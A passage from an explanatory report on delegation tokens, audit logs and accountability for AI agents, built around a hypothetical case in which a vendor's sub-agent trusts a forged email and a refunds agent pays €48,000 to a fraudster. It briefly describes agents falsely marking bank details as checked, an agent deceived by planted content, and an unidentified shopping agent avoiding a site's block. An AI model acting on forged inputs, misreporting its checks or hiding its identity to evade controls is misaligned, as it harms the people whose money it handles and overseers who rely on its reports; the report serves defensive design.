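The outermost actor is making the current request, and the earliest actor is nested most deeply. An investigator can therefore trace the chain back from the vendor's sub-agent to the refunds agent and see that both act for the caseworker.

However, Jones and colleagues make the earlier actors "informational only". A system that receives the token must use only the token's main claims and the current actor to decide whether to allow the request. The supplier list could reject the vendor's sub-agent, but it could not reject a trusted agent on the grounds that an untrusted one came earlier in the chain. An office that wanted such a rule would have to apply it when its authorisation server decides whether to issue the token.

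Nested claims also record how authority passed along the chain, which can differ from how information passed. The payment token would still omit the sub-agent, which supplied the forged account number but never contacted the payments system.

### Narrowing authority at each hop

Each token exchange can remove permissions. The refunds agent has to make payments, but the vendor's sub-agent only has to read the supplier list, so the scope of its token above is limited to reading. A forger who took complete control of the sub-agent could use that token only to read suppliers' records. If exchanges didn't narrow permissions, every agent added to a chain would give an attacker another way to reach the payments system.

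Narrowing also helps with what the programmer Norm Hardy named the "confused deputy" problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by many customers. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and that directory held the billing records too. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the permissions meant for the customer's request from those meant for its own work.

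The refunds agent was in a similar position. The forger could not change supplier 3317's bank details, but the agent could, and a false account number was enough to make it do so. A delegation token would have recorded the change but not prevented it, because the agent was authorized to make it. A narrower token, such as one that let the agent pay suppliers only at accounts already on file, might have prevented it.

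Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, an agent reaches a tool through a program called an MCP server, which often has to call another service in turn. The protocol's authorisation rules forbid the server from forwarding the agent's token to that service, a shortcut that makes such confusion more likely. The server needs a separate token for the other service, and it must reject any token that was not issued for the server itself.

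If the payments system accepted forwarded tokens, it might record a call from the MCP server as a call from the agent. The agent could also send the same token straight to the payments system and avoid any limits that the MCP server enforces. A dishonest server could use the tokens it received at every other service that accepted them. The ban doesn't specify how the server should get its second token. As of October 2025, this often depended on custom code, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

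### What a service should be able to verify

Tokens like these identify the calling agent but contain little information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. The credential would also contain information about the agent, such as what it cannot do.

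In their example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that do not show it can only read text. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it all the patient's records, including a video assessment. The agent makes its diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credentials had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Identifying an agent can therefore prevent harm as well as help to trace it, but someone has to know the agent's weaknesses and describe them honestly. The vendor, for example, might not have disclosed that its sub-agent believes forged emails.

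South's paper for the OpenID Foundation finds existing standards adequate for an agent that uses one organisation's tools while its user waits. They work less well when an agent crosses into another organisation, keeps working long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. For example, an agent in a team's chat channel may take requests from people with different permissions, but a token with one subject can represent only one of them. South knows of no widely used protocol for this situation. If the refunds agent clears a backlog that three caseworkers built up, the office will have to decide which caseworker the token names.

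### Hops between organisations

In the nested token above, the city's server names an agent that belongs to the vendor. That name is useful only if the city can trust the vendor to identify its agents correctly and both organizations' systems interpret the claims in the same way. In April 2026 there was still no consistent method for doing this. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft for the Internet's technical standards body, McGuinness (2026) explains that existing specifications supply the parts but no common way to represent delegated actors across the main kinds of token, or to show what type of actor each one is. As a result, a company that receives another's token might not be able to tell that the actor is an AI agent. The draft proposes a common method, but it is one person's submission and not yet a standard.

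Authority is also harder to revoke after it has been delegated several times. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token for a new one does not closely link the two. If the office cancelled the caseworker's token after discovering the fraud, the sub-agent's token might keep working until it expired.

How serious this is depends partly on where tokens are narrowed. If every agent has to ask a central server for each new token, the server can stop issuing them, but every request takes time. Some newer tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions and pass the token on without contacting anyone. That is faster and works between organisations with no shared server, but the issuer may not know who holds the narrowed copies. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, to limit the harm if it is cancelled late.

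*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a scheme called VERA that treats delegations as links in a network. Cancelling one link removes an agent's access only if no other independent path authorises it. If the refunds agent and the invoices agent had both delegated look-ups to the vendor's sub-agent, the office could cancel the link from the refunds agent and the sub-agent would keep working for the invoices team. This is convenient in ordinary use, but after a fraud the office would need to remember to cancel both links.

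### Authority for a single transaction

A token valid for an hour may cover hundreds of payments. Several proposals instead tie authority to one action. In SUDP, another scheme in Zhou and Zhang's survey, a user approves a standardised description of an operation. The agent never holds the credentials. A separate program holds them and carries out the operation only if it matches the approved description.

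Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to payments in *Provable Authority*. Their system computes a digest, a short string derived from the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details, so changing any of these changes the digest. A person approves the digest, and the system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. The system sets aside part of the budget before issuing the credential, so two agents that check the balance at the same moment cannot both spend the last €1,000. Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, a company with a payment platform designed to enforce this protocol, so they are not neutral judges of it.

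The digest protects against an agent making a different payment from the one a person approved. It would still have matched in the payments office, because the forged account number was already in the batch when the approver accepted it. Under Blackburn and colleagues' rules, an agent needs a person's separate approval when a payment goes to a changed destination. The approver would then have seen supplier 3317 on its own instead of as one line among 140, but would still have had to telephone the supplier to find out that the change was false.

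Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, adds evidence of what the user originally wanted. The user signs a record of the instruction, called an Intent Mandate, and later a Cart Mandate for the specific purchase. If the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself. This would fill an important gap in the delegation token, which contains no trace of the caseworker's request, although signing a vague instruction such as "clear the backlog" would not make it more specific.

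### Where the chain breaks

A single hop that uses an API key loses both identities. Many older systems accept only API keys, and South recommends a gateway that reads an agent's detailed token and exchanges it for the key that the older system expects. That lets an office introduce agent identities without replacing its payments software. But if the key belongs to svc-pay, the payments system will still record only svc-pay, and the office will need the gateway's records to find out which agent acted.

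An agent that operates a web browser clicks and types in a session where the user has already logged in, and the website has almost no way to tell its actions from the user's. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let agents cryptographically sign their web requests. The signature would identify the platform that runs the agent, so a shop could recognise a well-known company's agent, but the signature alone would not show which customer had sent it.

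Even a complete chain of tokens may not show which copy of an agent acted. South observes that an agent's identity is often only a client ID, which the software receives when it registers with a service. Twenty copies of the refunds agent could be running at once under the same ID, each reading different emails. The actor claim would then identify the program but not the copy that handled supplier 3317. Some services let any client register itself without a link to a developer or company, so the ID may not identify anyone. An organisation can give each copy running on computers it controls its own short-lived identity, but another company may be unable to verify it.

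An agent can also use a valid token for a purpose nobody intended. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence an agent's decision from a source that may grant the agent authority. An agent can learn from an email that a supplier has moved banks, but the email should not count as permission to change the supplier's record. An access token cannot show which email the agent relied on.

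### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Courts have started to consider who is acting when an agent works through a customer's login. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The customer's own browser then contacts Amazon.

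Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use an identifying string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

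In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought customers' permission didn't matter if Amazon had refused permission. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing one judge suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself.

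The court did not adopt that comparison. On 4 August it cancelled the order, reasoning that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the customer who gained access. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September. The ruling therefore stands, and the suit can continue in the district court.

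When the Assistant uses a customer's session, it impersonates the customer in the technical sense, because Amazon's computers receive only the customer's identity. The court also attributed the access to the customer, but it did so because of how the software was built. If Perplexity's servers had logged in to Amazon directly with the customer's password, the court might have decided that Perplexity gained access, even though the account name and the purchase would have been the same. An account name alone may therefore not be enough to show who legally gained access.

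The court also did not decide who is responsible for what the Assistant does. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the court as saying it had not considered whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, such as claims for damages. The result might also differ for a more independent agent.

The city controls both the refunds agent and the payments system, so it gains by making the agent identify itself. Had Perplexity's agent identified itself to Amazon, Perplexity would have given a competitor the means to shut out its product. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival that undermines Amazon's advertising. Amazon can reply that a shop needs to know whether it is dealing with a customer or a program. Both arguments have some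 force, but as long as an agent that identifies itself risks being blocked, its maker has a reason to prefer impersonation to delegation.

That choice may leave customers exposed to claims from Amazon, since the ruling does not prevent Amazon from enforcing its terms of service against them. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what claims Amazon could now bring. If the customer is the one who gained access, Amazon might hold the customer to a ban on unidentified agents, even though Perplexity decided that the Assistant would not identify itself.

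## What a log must record, and what it cannot show

A delegation token does not record the caseworker's request, the approver's click or the sub-agent's part in the payment. An investigator would have to find those in a log, but ordinary logs tend to record isolated events such as "payment executed". *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to connect these events.

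In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, so does not know whom to ask for a refund.

### Four kinds of record

The architecture has four types of record:

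- An **interaction record** contains a message between a person and an agent or between two agents, such as an instruction, an approval or a refusal.
- An **action record** describes something an agent did in another system, such as changing a supplier's bank details.
- A **delegation record** shows who passed authority to whom, what it covered and when it expires.
- An **authorisation transition record** shows a change in what an agent may do. It gives the permissions before and after, and who or what caused the change.

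The log needs the last type because an agent's permissions can change during a task, for instance when a person approves a step or a token expires. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

All the records from one task carry the same trace identifier, and each points to the event that led to it. Each participant in the chain keeps its own records and passes the identifiers along with each request. An auditor can collect the records afterwards and reconstruct the chain, so no central observer has to watch all of it.

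A trace identifier is only a label, however. If the office kept its shared key, any program with a copy could attach another task's identifier to its own request, so agents still need separate credentials. Kühlewind and Birkholz require an agent that signs its own records to use a key tied to its own identity, never a long-lived shared one.

### Who keeps the record

An agent's own log can help find faults, but outsiders have little reason to trust it when the agent's conduct is in dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore assign the recording to a separate auditing service. The systems an agent uses also record each request as they received it, whatever the agent reports. If the refunds agent's log and the payments system's log disagreed about an account number, an auditor would know where to start looking.

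The design also allows the computer that runs an agent to record the agent's actions, which is simpler, but then whoever controls the agent could falsify its log. To guard against this, an organisation can use an independent recorder or register each record with an outside party as soon as it exists.

Two kinds of evidence can support a record. *Attestation* is signed evidence of where the record came from, which helps establish that it is authentic. It can include the software running at the time and its configuration. A *transparency log* is a list that lets people add entries but not change or remove them. It issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed with that content.

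If someone in the payments office invented a record a week after the fraud to shift the blame, it would have no receipt from the day of the payment. But if a faulty program produced a wrong record at 14:02 and registered it at once, the receipt would be genuine. Attestation would expose the error only if someone had tampered with the program or its settings. A bug in the approved version would pass both checks, as some of Horizon's bugs might have.

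### The payment as eight linked records

Now suppose the payments office had given each agent its own identity and adopted this design. In this version, the approver's click gives the refunds agent a few minutes to carry out the batch. The fraud would leave these records, all with the same trace identifier:

| Record | Follows | Type | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Interaction | Caseworker asks the refunds agent to clear the backlog | Caseworker's software |
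| 2 | 1 | Delegation | Refunds agent lets the vendor's sub-agent read supplier records | City's auditing service |
| 3 | 2 | Action | Sub-agent opens an email about supplier 3317 | Vendor |
| 4 | 3 | Interaction | Sub-agent returns the new account number | City's auditing service |
| 5 | 4 | Interaction | Approver accepts a batch of 140 items | Approval software |
| 6 | 5 | Authorisation transition | Refunds agent may change bank details and pay until 14:05 | Authorisation server |
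| 7 | 6 | Action | Refunds agent changes supplier 3317's bank details | Payments system |
| 8 | 7 | Action | Refunds agent pays €48,000 to the new account | Payments system |

Record 7 replaces the line "svc-pay updated supplier 3317 at 14:02". In the draft's sample format, whose field names are provisional, it might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "record-7",
  "trace_id": "backlog-17",
  "parent_id": "record-6",
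  "timestamp": "2026-06-01T14:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "refunds-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "caseworker" },
  "action": {
    "target": "payments.city.example",
    "operation": "change_bank_details"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["caseworker", "refunds-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["change-bank-details", "pay"],
    "expires_at": "2026-06-01T14:05:00Z"
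  }
}
```

The office had to find out which actor changed the bank details, on whose authority, and who must answer for it. Record 7 identifies the refunds agent as the actor, which clears the invoices team. An investigator can follow the links back from there to the sub-agent and the forged email, neither of which appears in record 7.

Records 1, 2, 5 and 6 are evidence about authority. They contain the caseworker's exact words, show that the refunds agent gave an outside company access to supplier records, and show that the approver's click made the payment possible. But they do not settle whether "clear the backlog" covered a change of bank details. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave that kind of judgement to an auditor, who compares the agent's actions with the user's intent and the permissions in force.

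Someone would also have to judge whether one click authorised an item the approver never read. If record 5 included what the approver's screen displayed and for how long, the auditor could tell whether the approver had a realistic chance of noticing the change of bank.

None of the eight records shows who must answer for the payment. The caseworker, the approver and the vendor appear in them because they took part in the task. The head of the office and the engineer do not appear, although the head may be the person the council should question. An investigator who treated the trace as a complete list of suspects would repeat the mistake of looking only at the people nearest the event.

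### Limits the designers admit

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture does not solve.

A log cannot show what happened inside a service whose operator refuses to record it. In the payments office, record 3 depends on the vendor. Without it, the city would know what the refunds agent asked for and which account number came back, but not where the number came from. The architecture records that evidence is missing, so the gap would at least be visible. The city could also require such records in the vendor's contract.

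Another is collusion among the operators. If the people who run the agent, the services, the recorder and the transparency log all agree to falsify the evidence, an auditor has nothing reliable to compare it with. A less extreme version is common. The city would run nearly everything in the table, so supplier 3317 would largely have to trust its account of what happened. Registering the records with an outside transparency log would prevent the city from rewriting them after a complaint, but not from leaving something out at the start.

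The third problem is that the records may not show the aims of the AI model that drives the agent. An auditor can see that the sub-agent opened an email and returned an account number, but may not be able to see why it trusted the email. Interaction records can include the model's written reasoning where the model makes it available. That reasoning may give an investigator a useful lead, but it may not be the real cause of what the agent did, as with the Replit agent's confession. The architecture is also meant for use after the event, so it does not stop a payment, and using the records to control agents while they work is outside its scope.

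*EP Architecture* (2026), another technical draft on evidence about agents' actions, considers ordinary logging adequate within a single trusted organisation that does not have to prove anything to outsiders. If all the programs on svc-pay belonged to the city and nobody outside it could suffer a loss, separate accounts and a decent log might be enough. The stronger evidence is worthwhile because the vendor and the supplier are involved.

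### Progress towards a standard

Linked records are useful only if different companies' systems can read them. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, to hold a session on the subject, with the aim of forming a working group. In the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argued that existing tools each capture part of what an agent does but offer no common way to find out who initiated an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way.

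The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. Flanagan (2026) recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a session still took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF describes as an initial discussion of a topic that interests its community. According to the IETF agenda, half an hour was set aside to discuss what a working group should cover, and no one could present draft solutions.

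It is not yet clear whether the IETF will form the group. The architecture is still a draft by two individuals and will expire in March 2027 unless they update or replace it. It leaves essential parts to future work, such as the exact format of the records and the way to pass a trace identifier from one company to another. The payments office could build its own version now, but the vendor might not be able to use it.

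### Whether a complete log identifies the faulty agent

Even with a perfect log, someone has to decide where the task went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from logging. One trace can support several explanations, and people who blame the last visible error confuse where a fault appeared with what caused it. Without a good way to identify causes, a complete trace can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". In the payments office, the last visible steps were the approver's click and the refunds agent's change, both after the sub-agent had accepted the forgery.

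Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI models could find the cause of a failure themselves. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular question. The other, Magentic-One, has five agents and was built by hand.

Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*. Let *Z* be 1 if a run of the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, *τ*, in which agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run *τ′*. The mistake was decisive if

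*Z(τ)* = 1 and *Z(τ′)* = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause. Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and tried three ways of searching them. These are its average scores across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

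| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model read the whole log, it identified the agent about half the time but did worse than chance at finding the step. The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps all three methods almost never found the step.

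The methods were more useful across many failures. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents most often made the decisive error, although they were often wrong about individual cases. An office could use results like these to decide which agent to repair first, but it would be unfair to use them to decide who was at fault for a particular payment.

Newer methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how later steps depend on earlier ones, identified the right agent in 68.0 per cent of algorithm-generated logs and the exact step in 46.0 per cent. For hand-crafted logs, the figures were 73.0 and 29.1 per cent. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which removes irrelevant detail before a model looks for the error, found the agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the step in 50.0 per cent.

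In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, most guesses at the faulty step were within five steps of it on algorithm-generated logs, but many were more than 30 steps away on hand-crafted logs. Stronger models may improve on all these figures, although *FALAT* found that larger models were not reliably better without a structured search. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models already contain the information needed to identify the faulty step but fail to express it. If so, there may be a way to improve them that takes fewer resources.

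### Disagreement about the right answer

These scores measure agreement with an answer that people chose, and people sometimes disagree. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, three experienced developers independently examined complete traces. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Better logs cannot remove this disagreement, because the developers already had the full record.

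Some disagreement about what caused a failure is reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that experts can have different assumptions about how a task should have gone, so its benchmark keeps several experts' answers and reasons instead of forcing a consensus. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers have no shared definition of what they are trying to identify. It also warns that current methods tend to mistake later symptoms for causes and to miss cases where several small errors together caused harm.

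The choice of rule would matter to the city and the vendor. *CoLFA* (2026) describes the rule that LongRCA, another benchmark, uses when one agent hands work to another. The agent that gave the instruction is at fault if the instruction already contained the decisive error, and the recipient is at fault if it departed from the instruction or introduced a new decisive error. Agents that merely pass an error along are not the root cause. The vendor's sub-agent introduced the false account number, so it is at fault under this rule unless the refunds agent had told it to trust whatever its emails contained.

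If checking the number was the refunds agent's job, that agent would instead be at fault under a rule that assigns blame to whichever agent was supposed to catch the error. The vendor would prefer this rule. Both companies could accept every record in the trace and still dispute which agent had failed.

Both rules assign fault only to agents in the log, so neither can assign it to the engineer or the head of the office. That is sensible for programmers who want to know which component to fix, but it is a problem if an organisation treats the result as a finding about responsibility.

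### Faults that spread between agents

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* observes that failures in groups of agents rarely result directly from one error at one step. Looking for a single decisive step could be especially misleading if agents copied bad habits from one another.

The invoices agent might start marking suppliers' bank details as checked without checking them, and the approver might accept its work. The refunds agent might then see this and do the same. If one of the refunds agent's payments went to a thief, the decisive error may well be that agent's own false mark, because a proper check would have prevented the loss. But a replacement agent would see the same examples and might pick up the same habit, so the office would also have to correct the other agents and stop accepting unchecked work.

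A trace identifier could even hide the source of the problem, because it links the records of one task and the refunds agent might have picked up the habit during a different task last month. An investigator would need to search across tasks for what each agent had seen as well as what it had done. The forged email about supplier 3317 is a simpler case, since the sub-agent was deceived once, without another agent setting a bad example.

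### Legal duties to keep logs

Some organisations are legally required to keep logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's second Payment Services Directive as rules that require financial transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable.

The EU's AI Act sets a more specific duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Article 12 says these systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their life, events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

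These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

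Even then, the refunds agent would probably fall outside them, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that decided which residents qualified for a benefit would probably fall within them. Article 12 also does not require every high-risk system to record which agent acted and for whom. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those logs must include who verified the results. For other systems, the Act requires traceability appropriate to their purpose, so regulators and courts may have to decide whether a log full of entries under a shared account meets that standard.

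### The cost to privacy

A log that contains a person's instructions can reveal much more about them than a list of actions. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, accepts that identifying agents can help settle who is liable when something goes wrong. But while a list of actions might show that someone visited several airline websites, their instructions could also reveal that they have a medical condition and are travelling to a job interview they want to hide from their employer.

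Flanagan is particularly worried that different services could use shared identifiers to connect one person's activities. Someone might use an agent to look for housing, manage an illness and buy presents, and a company that could link those tasks would learn a great deal about that person. Often a service does not need to know who the person is, because it can check that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it.

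Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge these risks and suggest several ways to limit them. One source of risk is the trace identifier that makes their design useful. As it passes between companies, it can reveal that a larger task exists and roughly how big it is. The accompanying delegation chain can also reveal who took part earlier.

One option is to register only a hash of sensitive content, a short digest like the one Blackburn and colleagues compute from a payment's details. The city could keep the forged email on its own computers and register the hash with an outside transparency log. If it later showed the email to a court, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the email had not changed. This works only if the city keeps the original, because nobody can recover an email from its hash. Registering the hash still reveals that something happened at a certain time. A hash also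 gives weak protection to data that is easy to guess, such as "approved" or "refused", unless the system adds a secret random value before hashing.

A company could also give each service a different identifier for the same person or task. The vendor and the bank could not then compare their records and discover that both concerned the same caseworker. An auditor would need a key to match the identifiers, and whoever held that key could still reconstruct everything. The company could instead encrypt a common identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves the organisation.

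These measures would suit the payments office fairly well. The caseworker acts in an official role, so the city's auditor has good reason to know who they are, but the vendor can look up a supplier without the caseworker's name. The people waiting for refunds have a stronger claim to privacy, since the records may contain their bank details and their reasons for requesting a refund. Hashing would keep both out of the shared log.

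Consumers are harder to protect. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing needs the full trace to get a refund, but has no auditing department to hold the key. The company that runs the agent would probably hold it, and that company may want the shopper's data and may also be at fault.

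## Roles that keep someone answerable

Even a complete log would not show who must answer for the €48,000 payment, so the payments office has to decide that separately. Thompson recommends deciding it in advance, which means giving people roles. But giving someone a role without the power and knowledge to do the job only settles whom to blame, and does not make it fair to question them.

### Six roles

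| Role | Answers for | Power the holder needs | Knowledge the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the agent | Whether the agent should be running, and within what limits | To pause it, change its instructions and stop using a vendor | What it can reach, what it has done and who has complained |
| Issuer of the credential | What each account may do and who holds its key | To refuse a request and cancel a key | What each program needs, and when it stops needing it |
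| Person who sets the task | What they asked for | To limit or cancel the task | What the agent might do to complete it |
| Approver | Letting a particular action go ahead | To refuse without penalty, with time to check | What the action will do, and where the facts behind it came from |
| Independent recorder | Whether the record is complete and unaltered | To collect entries directly from each system | Which entries to expect, so that a missing one stands out |
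| Forum | Judging the others fairly | To demand answers and bring about consequences | Enough technical advice to challenge the answers |

Like Thompson's executives, the owner needs to know only which kinds of mistake are likely, but must be able to stop the agent immediately, without a committee's approval. Only one person should own the agent at a time, and a dated register should list the owners and deputies. If the register lists only "the refunds team", the council must first find out who on the team was supposed to be watching the agent.

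The issuer is often an engineer handling a manager's request on a deadline, as with svc-pay. The engineer can fairly be held answerable for excessive permissions only if they could have refused the request and had been told what the program was for.

A caseworker who tells an agent to "clear the backlog" is answerable for that request, but not for every method the agent might choose. The caseworker is answerable for more if the software shows a warning that the agent may change suppliers' bank details and lets the caseworker forbid it.

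The forum's powers affect whom it blames. If the council can question the approver but not the vendor or the head of the office, it will hear far more about the approver's mistakes than about anyone else's.

### Separation of duties

Some of these roles should belong to different people, a rule accountants call separation of duties. One person authorises a transaction, another handles the money and a third keeps the books, because a cashier who also keeps the books can steal and then hide the theft. When the work is divided, a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

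The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued in 1987 that separation of duties was central to commercial computer security, whereas the military cared more about secrecy. In their model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system controls who may run each one so that no single person can complete every step of a transaction. The person who certifies a program may not run it.

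In the payments office, the equivalent would be that an agent's owner does not issue its credentials and whoever sets a task does not approve the result. Nobody should be able to edit a log of their own actions or sit on the forum that judges those actions.

The account svc-pay violated separation of duties because it could both change bank details and make payments. Giving each agent its own account would not help if every account kept both powers. Splitting the powers between two agents would not be enough either, because separation of duties depends on the second party checking the transaction independently. Two agents that read the same forged email can make the same mistake without conspiring.

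The second check therefore needs a different source of information, such as a telephone number that was on file before the email arrived. Banks can also supply one. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. Business customers can switch this check off when they submit payments in batches, which is when an approver is least likely to notice a wrong number.

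### Rules that give every user a name

Some industries have long required individual accounts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied its rule 21 CFR Part 11 to drug companies' electronic records since 1997. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the company may never reassign it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The payments office's approver clicked once, without stating whether that meant "I checked these 140 items" or "I have no objection".

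FDA guidance from 2018 applies the principle to shared logins. Staff may share an account that can only view data, but not one used for actions that the company must be able to trace to a person, including a second person's review.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, also requires a unique identity for each user. Version 4 allows shared accounts only as an exception. A manager must approve the use, the company must document the reason and limit the time, and every action must be traceable to an individual. Since March 2025, similar conditions have applied when a person logs in through an account meant for a program. If these rules covered svc-pay, an engineer who typed commands under its name would need permission, and the commands would have to be traceable to that engineer. The rules apply less directly to three programs that share the account automatically, although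 the standard's requirement to give program accounts only the access they need would be a reason to object to svc-pay.

Inspectors can check compliance with these rules fairly easily, and the FDA has cited drug factories for sharing logins. It is harder to tell how much wrongdoing the rules prevent, because they cover whole industries and leave no obvious group of similar, uncovered companies for comparison.

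### Lending an account to one person at a time

Individual accounts are sometimes impractical, for instance when an old machine has only one administrator account. Many companies then keep the password in a digital vault. An employee logs in to the vault under their own name and asks to borrow the account, and sometimes a manager must approve the request. The vault opens the session or releases the password, blocks other borrowers until the employee has finished, and then changes the password so that any copy stops working.

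SAP's business software has emergency accounts that people can borrow. Each account has an owner, who decides who may borrow it, and a controller, who reviews the log of what the borrower did. As with an official post, only one person holds the account at a time, and the vault's records show who held it.

The payments office could lend svc-pay to one program at a time without replacing its payments software. If the refunds agent had borrowed the account from 14:00 to 14:10, the office could trace the 14:02 log line to that agent. But the other programs would have to wait, and a batch that ran late could delay the nightly script. Lending would also leave the account's permissions unchanged, so it would not give the office separation of duties.

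### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Identifying the program or employee that acted does not settle who answers for the way an organisation works. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the firm gives to the regulator. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. Drawing up such a map for the payments office would have shown that nobody was in charge of svc-pay.

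To hold a named manager at fault, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it removed this requirement before it took effect.

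The case of the bank TSB closely resembles the city's problem with its vendor. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier. The supplier had done much of the technical work, but Abarca had to answer for how much the bank relied on the supplier's assurances.

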